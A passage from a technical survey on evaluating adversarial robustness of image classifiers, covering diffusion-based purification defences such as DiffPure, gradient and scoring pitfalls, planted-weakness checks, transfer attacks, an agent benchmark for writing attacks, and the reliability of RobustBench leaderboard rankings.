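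x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. On the usual scale for diffusion models, this noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255, while the attacker may change each pixel value by at most eight. The noise should hide the perturbation, and the denoising should restore something close to the original picture. Adding more noise hides larger perturbations but makes the picture harder to recover.

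DiffPure combines randomness with a long loop, so attacking it takes a lot of computation. If purification takes 100 denoising steps, a 200-step PGD attack that averages 20 runs needs 400,000 passes through the diffusion network for one image, plus the backward passes. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a reduced version with only nine denoising steps, which took two high-end graphics processors two days for 64 images. At that rate, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 15,000 processor hours. The attack left 14.1% of the 64 images correctly classified, with a Wilson interval of 8% to 25%.

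Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images to save computation, but they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set. Subtracting one from the other therefore combines results from different sets of images. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255 under AutoAttack with EOT. The best comparable adversarially trained network without extra data scored 65.24%.

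They calculated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process and uses little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice small numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

### Small subset or weak attack?

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also tested DiffPure on 512 random images. Using PGD with the adjoint method, they reported 74.38% robust accuracy. They then calculated the gradient through a "surrogate", a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, which made direct calculation possible. Robust accuracy fell to 46.84%.

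The sampling margin for 512 images is at most 4.3 percentage points either way, so the small subset can't explain a gap of 27.5. Nie and colleagues had also checked that most of the other defences scored about the same on their subset as on the full test set. The poor gradient made the original figure too high by more than 20 points.

Du and colleagues later ran PGD with exact gradients on a different random set of 510 images and measured a robust accuracy of 41.76%. BPDA was a much weaker attack, leaving robust accuracy at 86.08% on the same images, because it treated the whole diffusion process as if it left the image unchanged. That approximation works for JPEG compression but gives a very poor gradient for diffusion.

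The choice of attack algorithm mattered less when the gradients were exact. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD, with accuracy at 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, and recommended PGD for purification defences. Using exact gradients, Du and colleagues got almost the same result from Auto-PGD (42.75%) as from ordinary PGD.

Small subsets give less precise estimates, but they can still show that a defence is weaker than reported. In another test, Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on only 60 images and measured about 57%, some 15 points more than on the 510. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries, so the settings may have differed as well. On ImageNet they used 100 images, and a ResNet-50 with DiffPure scored 22%, against 40.93% in the original paper, a gap of about four standard errors. For a WideResNet the scores were 34% and 44.39%, a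 gap of only about two standard errors, so this result alone is much weaker evidence that the original attack was too weak.

The same exact-gradient attack had an even larger effect on a defence that uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible a picture is. The defence takes 1,500 small random steps towards more plausible pictures. Its published robust accuracy under BPDA was 54.9%. Du and colleagues replaced one component with a smoother one so that exact gradients would work. On the same images and with the same budget, this version's robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack.

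### When the label changes from one run to the next

A randomised defence may classify an altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it gets the image wrong 10% of the time, a single test will usually count the image as correctly classified. An attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one error has a 65% chance of success. If the defence instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the chance of six or more wrong votes is about one in 7,000.

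Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing one purification underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit an image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both extremes on 256 CIFAR-10 images. They also found mistakes in the gradient code of earlier studies. For example, rounding could make the forward and backward passes run the diffusion network at slightly different time steps. These are the main results for DiffPure at 8/255:

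| Evaluation | Images | Attack and gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 512 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 512 | PGD, surrogate | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | 510 | PGD, exact, 50 purifications averaged | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | AutoAttack, exact, majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | AutoAttack, exact, all 10 must be correct | 17.19% |

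Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than Du and colleagues, but their majority result is only 2.3 points lower, well within the six-point margin for 256 images. The difference between 39.45% and 17.19% comes from the scoring rule. The lower figure suits a service where users can retry freely, and the higher one a service that takes a vote. Neither is directly comparable with a figure from a single purification.

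Scoring can also make a defence look worse than it is. If an attack checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error, it may record a chance error. An image that the defence gets wrong 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of being counted as broken. Du and colleagues therefore save the final image and test it again with fresh noise. When they retested *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on purification defences, this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper.

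Repeated purification also makes the measurement steadier. In three trials on the 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, but only from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. More purifications reduce the noise from the defence, but not the error from having only 60 images.

Researchers still disagree about the best way to average the gradients. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications weakens the attack, so their attack, DiffHammer, concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and saw no clear benefit. On DiffPure it broke three more images out of 256 than the ordinary attack, but on another purifier, GDMP, it broke fewer.

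### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This attack uses a measure of visual similarity to restrict changes to the image, instead of limiting the largest change to a pixel value. Its results therefore belong to a different threat model and don't show that DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to zero.

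Some newer purifiers looked robust because of a simpler mistake in their evaluation. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The original evaluation reported robust accuracies of about 92%, but its code did not compute derivatives through this guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included them, the accuracy of one version fell from 92.67% to 25.78% with majority voting, and to 2.73% when every purified copy had to be classified correctly.

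Tests of newer purification defences have improved unevenly. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) follows Lee and Kim's advice and uses 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, but only 20 on ImageNet, where the images are much larger. *NADD* (2026) also follows their protocol, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

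*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against the smooth attack from DiffBreak. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0%, while the new purifier remained substantially more robust. This is a demanding test, but the attack was developed for earlier purifiers. DiffPure looked strong until other groups worked on its gradients, so the new purifier needs similar independent testing.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

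Waiting for another group to build a better attack can take years. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a quicker check. They change the defended model so that an adversarial image certainly exists within the budget, and then see whether the original attack can find one. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
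2. Make many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the budget, and at least one copy at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the clean image.

Each copy at the edge is a known adversarial image, so a good attack should succeed nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random changes. If those succeed almost as often as the attack, the planted image was too easy to find.

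Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defences, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also examined. For eleven of the thirteen, the original attacks failed the test. The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found a planted image only 4% of the time, because a coding mistake let some layers change their behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed every time. On the real defence, robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

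A detector needs two tests, since an attack must fool the classifier without being flagged. In the first, the attack must find a planted image that the detector doesn't flag. In the second, it must find one that the detector does flag, which an attack that ignores the detector can't do reliably. An attack on one published detector scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

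The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The two-class model makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test could not expose this flaw. In the other evaluation, random changes found the planted image more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

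Because the two-class design has only one wrong class, the test also can't show whether an attack chooses its target classes badly, a fault that made ordinary PGD many points weaker on some defences. A pass therefore rules out certain faults in the attack but can't confirm the robust accuracy. An attack that fails the test may still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences scored below 95%, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

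### AI agents that write the attack

An AI agent can read a defence's paper and code and then write a new attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful adjustment to its defence, which was a fair conclusion about fixed attack programs in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents succeed.

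In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe searching more than 600,000 papers and narrowing them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work. The final benchmark has 51 real implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaner versions from an online course about evaluating robustness.

In the July 2025 version, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise-like defences and 37% of the real ones. The best result on real defences in the March version was 21%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

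These results cover models available by mid-2025, so they are far out of date as a measure of what agents can do in December 2026. Some of the defences already had published attacks that might have been in the models' training data, although giving the agents those papers did not help much. Breaking one implementation is also not conclusive evidence against a defence, because the implementation may be simplified or use poor settings.

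Agents could help researchers try many different attacks on a defence before publishing it, but an agent's failure to break the defence would be only weak evidence of robustness.

### An oscillating network from September 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report high robustness from a network trained without attacked images. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a common direction. The network starts them in random directions, updates them nine times and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 86.81% and its robust accuracy was 76.63%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and took about 358 times as much computation to train.

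Habibi and colleagues handled the randomness in a standard way. They used AutoAttack-rand, a version for random defences that runs Auto-PGD with two losses, and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. Nine updates should also be few enough for ordinary software to calculate exact gradients, so the memory problem that made early tests of DiffPure misleading shouldn't arise.

The attacks passed several other checks. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, and the last 50 steps made little difference. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left 81.81% of images correctly classified, so the gradient attacks were stronger. AutoAttack-rand also reduced the accuracy of a closely related network with four-dimensional oscillators to 0.03%, so it can break at least some networks of this kind.

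One check failed because images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the oscillating network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack, AutoAttack-rand, did. An attacker with full access to the network could have used the same images, so AutoAttack-rand must have missed errors. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce robust accuracy further.

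The headline figure should therefore be at most about 70.6%. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds would probably lower it further. AutoAttack-rand broke about 10% of all test images, and the transferred attack broke about 16%. The combined robust accuracy would be about 60% if they broke different images, and about 71% if the transferred attack broke every image that AutoAttack-rand did. The per-image results would give the exact figure without any new attacks.

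The comparison with DiffPure is also misleading. Habibi and colleagues list DiffPure at 71.29% under AutoAttack-rand and claim a lead of 5.34 points. Better attacks have since reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 42%, so its score under AutoAttack-rand is a poor measure of its robustness.

Habibi and colleagues don't state how many images they attacked. Their margin of ±0.76 points covers the variation between five trained networks but not the sampling error from the images. Their appendix lists two runs with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, so either a setting is missing from the table or the training is unstable.

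A version that starts its oscillators in fixed directions scored 76.81%, almost the same as the random one. This version would be good for finding missed errors, because the evaluator could run all four parts of standard AutoAttack on it without averaging over randomness. The evaluator could also start PGD from the images that fooled ResNet-50, and use a planted weakness to check whether the attack can find errors in this kind of network. Habibi and colleagues report none of these three tests.

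## Can adversarial images made for one model be used to test another?

The images that exposed missed errors in the oscillating network came from an attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many small benchmarks end with this kind of test, called a transfer attack, in which the evaluator attacks one network, saves the altered images and runs a second network on them. Testing the second network takes little compute because it classifies each image only once and the evaluator doesn't need to compute its gradients.

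### ResNet-34's images on DenseNet-121

In the New York exercise, the second network was DenseNet-121. *Adversarial Robustness of ResNet-34 on ImageNet* and igopalakrishna report the same Top-1 accuracies for it:

| Image set | ResNet-34 (attacked) | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121's drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.4% | 68.2% | – | – |
| FGSM | 43.2% | 29.2% | 39.0 points | 57% |
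| Targeted PGD | 0.6% | 15.6% | 52.6 | 77% |
| Patch | 23.4% | 42.4% | 25.8 | 38% |

The drops in DenseNet-121's accuracy have to be measured from its own clean baseline. It misclassified 84.4% of the PGD images, but it also misclassified 31.8% of the clean photographs, so not all of those errors can be attributed to the attack. Neither write-up gives a Top-5 accuracy for DenseNet-121, although igopalakrishna lists measuring it as part of the task.

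Other students got different results. rutujaingole found that FGSM images transferred best and PGD images less well. Nishanth2969 tested five networks and reports average transfer rates of 13.3% for FGSM and 9.7% for PGD, with DenseNet-121 losing 14.7% on average across the attacks. The write-up describes both the averages by attack and the averages by network as drops in accuracy. If they cover the same tests, the two sets should have the same mean, but the mean is 22.9% for the five attacks and 15.2% for the five networks.

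The budget may explain part of the disagreement. Nishanth2969's FGSM result on ResNet-34 was close to that of *Tutorial 10*, so Nishanth2969 may also have applied epsilon after normalisation, which would make the real budget about one level instead of five. This difference would affect transfer a lot, though it hardly matters in a white-box attack on a standard network.

A mistake in saving or reloading the first project's altered images could also have lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy, for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, if the loading code enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and crops the middle, it blurs the perturbation and cuts off the edges. Two quick controls would settle this. DenseNet-121 should still score 68.2% on clean photographs saved and reloaded in the same way, and ResNet-34 should score the same on the saved altered images as it did during the attack.

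### Why the images transfer

Two networks trained on the same photographs learn partly similar features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other a little. Let g be the gradient of the first network's loss and h the gradient of the second's. When FGSM uses g, the second network's loss changes by roughly

ε · Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) · hᵢ

If every hᵢ has the same size and the two gradients agree in sign on a fraction a of the pixel values, a transferred image has 2a − 1 times the effect of a white-box FGSM attack on the second network. In the linear example from the first section, the white-box attack shifted the total by about 30 and random noise shifted it by less than 0.1. With 52% agreement, barely better than chance, a transferred image would still shift the total by about 1.2, so images can transfer even when the two gradients are nearly at right angles.

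Adversarial images transfer better between networks that are more alike. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. With repeated FGSM, transfer was close to 100% between networks of different depths in the same family (DenseNet, ResNet or VGG), but it could be much lower between families. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 with PGD at 16/255. Of the resulting images, 79.6% fooled DenseNet-121 but only 21.2% fooled a vision transformer (ViT).

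The source model's training matters as well as its architecture. When Zhao and colleagues made their images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 instead of a standard one, the error rate of an adversarially trained target rose from 22.1% to 62.0%, while DenseNet-121's hardly changed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore criticises benchmarks that use only undefended source models. Letting the attacker choose a defended source increased the expected loss of accuracy on ImageNet by 4.22 points, to 2.15 times its previous value, which implies a rise from about 3.7 points to 7.9.

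### Steps, momentum and loss

More steps nearly always strengthen a white-box attack, but they can make the resulting images transfer less well, because the later steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source network. Momentum reduces this problem by averaging out erratic gradients. Another method, called DI or DIM, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of each pixel.

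Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs with a budget of 16/255. These are the shares of images that three networks misclassified:

| Attack | Network attacked | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM repeated for 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
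| The same with momentum | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| OPS, which adds random transformations and noise | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| VDC, designed for transformers | ViT | 51.6% | 74.2% | 100.0% |

Going from one step to ten doubled FGSM's success on ResNet-50 but reduced it on the other two networks. In the first row, the single-step images fooled a second network slightly more often than the one they were made for. The New York results showed the same pattern, with FGSM images doing more damage to DenseNet-121 than to ResNet-34, so that finding may not have been the error it seemed to be.

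Some attacks replace cross-entropy with a loss that disrupts the network's internal features. Zhao and colleagues found that the middle layers work best. The last layers are too specific to one network, and the first layers mostly respond to colours and textures. One such attack, FIA, fooled ViT on 61.8% of the images. But disrupting features isn't enough by itself. AA, which uses a plain feature loss, did worse than ordinary PGD on DenseNet-121.

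### Budgets and saved files

Transfer attacks generally need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, and 16/255 is now the usual limit. At that size, visible damage to the image may cause some of the errors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends 4/255 as the main test for untargeted transfer. For targeted transfer it keeps 16/255, because at 4/255 most attacks almost never produce the chosen label. It also compares robust and non-robust models of the same architecture, which helps separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

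Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test altered images as floating-point numbers in memory, although a real attacker would usually have to send a file. They recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG first. The rounding in a PNG file makes little difference to a perturbation of 16 levels, but it can undo an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. JPG compression also alters the picture and can push a pixel beyond the budget, so PNG is the better choice for a test with a strict L-infinity limit. In the New York exercise, igopalakrishna saved image files while Nishanth2969 saved the arrays of numbers, so the same attack might have scored differently in their two tests.

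### Surviving someone else's attack

If the saved files were sound, DenseNet-121's 15.6% accuracy on the PGD set is an upper bound on its robust accuracy at that budget. (The patch set doesn't count towards this bound, since it allows much larger changes in a small area.) The PGD images were made by attacking ResNet-34, so an attack using DenseNet-121's own gradients could make it misclassify the images it got right.

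The ViT column in the table shows how wide the gap can be. ViT correctly classified 85.5% of the momentum images made from ResNet-50, which would be an extraordinarily high robust accuracy at 16/255. When Wang and colleagues ran VDC on ViT itself with the same budget, ViT classified none of the images correctly. The attacks differ, but VDC also builds on momentum FGSM, and the main change is that the gradients come from ViT instead of ResNet-50.

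ViT's accuracy on images made without access to it depends heavily on the attack used. With the same source network and the same photographs, its accuracy was 92.5% on the set from repeated FGSM and 9.4% on the set from OPS. A saved set is therefore a poor way to rank models. It also disadvantages models related to the source network. Nishanth2969 ranks five networks for robustness by their average drop in accuracy on images made for ResNet-34, and ResNet-50 has the largest drop. That may only mean ResNet-50 is the most similar to ResNet-34. A set made on EfficientNet-B0, which had the smallest drop, could easily reverse the order.

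*ImageNet-Patch* is a more carefully made saved set of 50,000 test images, produced by applying ten adversarial patches, each aimed at a different class, to 5,000 ImageNet images. The patches were optimised against several networks at once so that they would transfer well, which makes the set a harder test than images made for a single network. It also takes little computing power to run. Poor results on the set demonstrate a weakness, but a network that does well still needs to be tested with a patch attack made for that network.

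### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Comparisons of transfer attacks often use weak baselines. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks on 5,000 validation images that their four convolutional networks all classified correctly. Many newer attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, but their developers often compared them with older attacks that used a single copy. When images made on Inception-v3 were tested on ResNet-50, the newer VT attack succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies. The older DI attack succeeded 65.38% of the time with one copy and 76.46% with 20. Under equal conditions, DI beat every later attack of its type that they tried.

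Wang and colleagues likewise found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than an earlier one, VMI-FGSM. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, which compares more than 30 methods on ten ImageNet models, also criticizes unfair comparisons and the narrow range of source and target models.

The two larger benchmarks still give conflicting results for particular attacks. Admix, which blends in a little of another image, averages 56.6% in the 2026 results, ahead of DIM at 49.6%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found it far behind DI. Wang and colleagues fixed the budget and the usual number of steps, but they apparently did not give every method the same number of copies. They recommend that researchers report the computation each attack uses, since without that information it's hard to tell whether an attack does better because of its method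 or because it uses more computation.

Their averages also include ResNet-50, the network under attack, where any attack with several steps is almost certain to succeed. In the published averages, FGSM succeeds 30.3% of the time and its ten-step version 27.7%. Without ResNet-50, FGSM's lead widens to 28.7% against 21.7%, which better describes how well the two attacks transfer.

The definition of success can also mislead, because both benchmarks count every wrong label, including mistakes the target would have made without the attack. One adversarially trained network in the tests by Zhao and colleagues misclassified 22.1% of the PGD images. Its clean accuracy on the same photographs was 77.8%, meaning it already got 22.2% wrong, so the attack did not raise its error rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids this problem by using only images that every system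 in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

### What transfer tests are good for

One good use of these images is to find errors that a white-box attack missed, including those hidden by gradient masking, as the ResNet-50 images did for the oscillating network. The source model should be as similar to the defended model as possible, ideally the same architecture trained without the defence, and the budgets must match. An adversarially trained source is also worth trying.

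Zhao and colleagues describe DiffPure, the diffusion-based defence, as surprisingly vulnerable to transfer attacks. It misclassified 8.3% of images without an attack, 13.1% of PGD images made on a standard ResNet-50, and 69.4% of those made on the adversarially trained one. That is a serious weakness at 16/255, but it can't be compared directly with white-box results at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, because the transfer attacker could change each pixel by four times as much.

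Transfer tests also help estimate the risk from attackers who can't see the model's weights. The transfer rate from a single source network is a poor estimate of this risk, since an attacker can pick the best source or combine several. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum FGSM on four convolutional networks at once fooled ViT on 32.2% of the images, more than twice the rate from ResNet-50 alone. An attacker who can query the model can also use attacks such as Square Attack, which a saved set of images doesn't cover.

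Zhao and colleagues tried their images on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. They made the images without knowing the model's weights or sending it trial queries. Images made with PGD on ResNet-50 succeeded 55% of the time. Images from the best attack, GAPF, which trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded 94% of the time. The service uses its own labels, so these rates aren't comparable with the ImageNet ones. The rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images and a margin of error of nearly ten points at 55%.

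## How robust are the best classifiers, and how far can leaderboard rankings be trusted?

RobustBench is the usual place to compare robust classifiers because its maintainers test every model in a given table on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and the same attack.

### The rules

*RobustBench* tests CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on the 10,000 test images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For ImageNet, it uses a budget of 4/255 and a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images. Other tables cover L2 changes and ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur.

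To enter the table, a developer must publish a paper and provide the trained weights. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. A run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. Developers may choose the resolution and cropping of the input images, since the maintainers count these as part of a model's design.

The maintainers don't accept defences that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each image, because no standard attack tests these reliably. The rule keeps out DiffPure, whose published robust accuracy turned out to be far too high. The maintainers acknowledge that the rule could bias the leaderboard by keeping out a defence that works.

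Anyone may submit results from a stronger attack, so the table has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the accuracy under AutoAttack alone. The other gives the lowest accuracy under any attack, called the best known robust accuracy, which is used to rank the models.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, since that suggests gradient masking. The k-winners-take-all network motivated this warning. AutoAttack left its accuracy at 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40%. But no warning appears if Square Attack misses the same errors as the other three attacks.

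### The highest scores

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the live RobustBench table, and the ImageNet figures come from the list that accompanies the *RobustBench* software. Robust accuracy is the best known figure, and each date is the paper's. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network, and MixedNUTS blends a robust classifier with a standard one. *MIMIR* (2023) describes a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of images before adversarial training.

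| Dataset and budget | Model | Paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | The same with MeanSparse | June 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
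| | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Swin-L from the ARES study | February 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | The same with MeanSparse | June 2024 | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| | MixedNUTS | August 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| | ConvNeXt-L from the ARES study | February 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| | Standard ResNet-50 | – | 76.52% | 0.00% |

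Both standard models get every image wrong at these budgets, so the leaders' 74% and 60% are a large improvement. Scores this low also make AutoAttack useless for ranking standard models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, uses FGSM and PGD instead, partly because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10%.

*VanillaBench* compared robust models with standard models, of exactly the same architecture where possible, and found that the robust ones had lower clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet rows don't show this difference because the standard model there, ResNet-50, is a much smaller and older design than Swin-L and has the lowest clean accuracy.

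These entries all date from 2024 or earlier, and *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the whole leaderboard had nothing newer. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted. The oscillating network from September 2026 had a higher headline score on CIFAR-10, but the transfer attack lowered that score to at most 70.59%, just below all five leaders.

### Is first place really better than second?

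Bartoldson and colleagues' best network leads the second-placed network in the CIFAR-10 table by 0.61 points, or 61 images. Whether this lead exceeds sampling error depends on how many images the two networks disagree on. By McNemar's test, a lead of g images is significant at the 5% level if the networks disagree on at most g²/3.84 images.

| Neighbouring entries | Lead | Lead in images | Most disagreements at which the lead is significant |
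|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st and 2nd | 0.61 points | 61 of 10,000 | 969 (9.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd and 3rd | 1.51 | 151 | Any possible number |
| CIFAR-10, 4th and 5th | 0.38 | 38 | 376 (3.8%) |
| ImageNet, 1st and 2nd | 0.12 | 6 of 5,000 | 9 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet, 2nd and 3rd | 0.64 | 32 | 266 (5.3%) |
| ImageNet, 4th and 5th | 0.02 | 1 | None |

The second CIFAR-10 entry is the leader with MeanSparse added, so the two probably agree on most images, and the 61-image gap between them is probably more than chance. The fourth and fifth are separate designs that could easily disagree on more than 3.8% of the images, which is enough for chance to explain the gap between them. On ImageNet, the top two are effectively tied, because two separately trained networks will almost certainly disagree on more than nine images. Most of the weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could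 count the disagreements.

When the maintainers extended the benchmark to ImageNet, they found that changing software library versions could move a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, more than the gap between first and second place. They now specify fixed versions. Rerunning AutoAttack with different random seeds makes almost no difference, with a standard deviation below 0.02 points in each of four tests.

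The attack's remaining weakness is usually small too. Xie and colleagues tried a stronger combination of attacks, which lowered scores by at most 0.15 points. A drop of that size could reverse the top two models on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Models that mix several networks are less predictable. The Mixing model, eighth on CIFAR-10, lost about a point under 17 attacks, which would probably put it behind the next two entries.

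It is also harder to tell which training method is best because each entry is normally a single trained network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports four training runs of one method on a small CIFAR-10 network, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. If large networks vary as much, two runs of the same method will often differ by 0.3 points or more.

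Network size has a much larger effect. Three entries from a 2021 paper on generated training data used 100 million synthetic images each. The smallest network scored 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%, with 25 places between the smallest and the largest. A model's rank is therefore weak evidence of how well its training method works, unless the model is compared with one of similar size trained on similar data.

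A second set of images provides a check on the ranking. Reznik and colleagues list AutoAttack results for 19 of the leaderboard's ImageNet models on the 1,000 images from the ARES study. The top two models swap places, with the ARES Swin-L at 62.3% and MIMIR's at 61.4%. But only four of the 171 pairs of models reverse order, all of them less than 0.8 points apart on the leaderboard, and one pair ties. Leads of two or three points therefore seem dependable, at least within this test, but leads of half a point often aren't.

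### What a common test has achieved

The strongest network of 2018, by Mądry and colleagues, scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 table. The current leader scores 73.71% on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and basic attack. Without a common test, it would be hard to tell how much of that 30-point rise came from better models and how much from weaker attacks.

The table is just as useful for identifying weak defences. Four published defences score below 1.5%, including one from ICCV and one from ICLR, two leading conferences. An earlier project, RobustML, relied on volunteers to design a new attack for each defence, but according to *RobustBench* they did so too rarely to keep up with the field. AutoAttack is less thorough than a good adaptive attack, but the maintainers can run it on every defence.

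### Fitting the test

Developers can run a public test as often as they like before submitting. *MIMIR*, for example, reports its robust accuracy on RobustBench's own 5,000 ImageNet images. Using the same images makes results easier to compare, but developers who also use them to choose between versions of a model will tend to report inflated scores, even if they are honest. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a training method, none of which helps, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score 0.37 points above the true value, three times the lead at the top of the ImageNet table.

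There are two things a model could fit, the images and the attack, and the evidence about them differs.

To check whether the results depend on the particular test images, the leaderboard's maintainers ran AutoAttack on two other datasets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer sample selected in a similar way, and CINIC-10 includes images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on both. This is good evidence that progress up to 2021 was not just overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set, but the comparison included none of the current leaders.

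The evidence for ImageNet is more mixed. All 19 models scored higher on the ARES images than on the leaderboard's, by an average of 1.6 points, whereas overfitting to the leaderboard's images should lower scores on other images. However, Xie and colleagues measured 57.26% for the ARES Swin-L, 2.3 points below its leaderboard score. Differences in image processing or sample difficulty could explain both results. All these images come from the same validation set, which many developers use to choose their settings, so a test on newly collected photographs would be more convincing.

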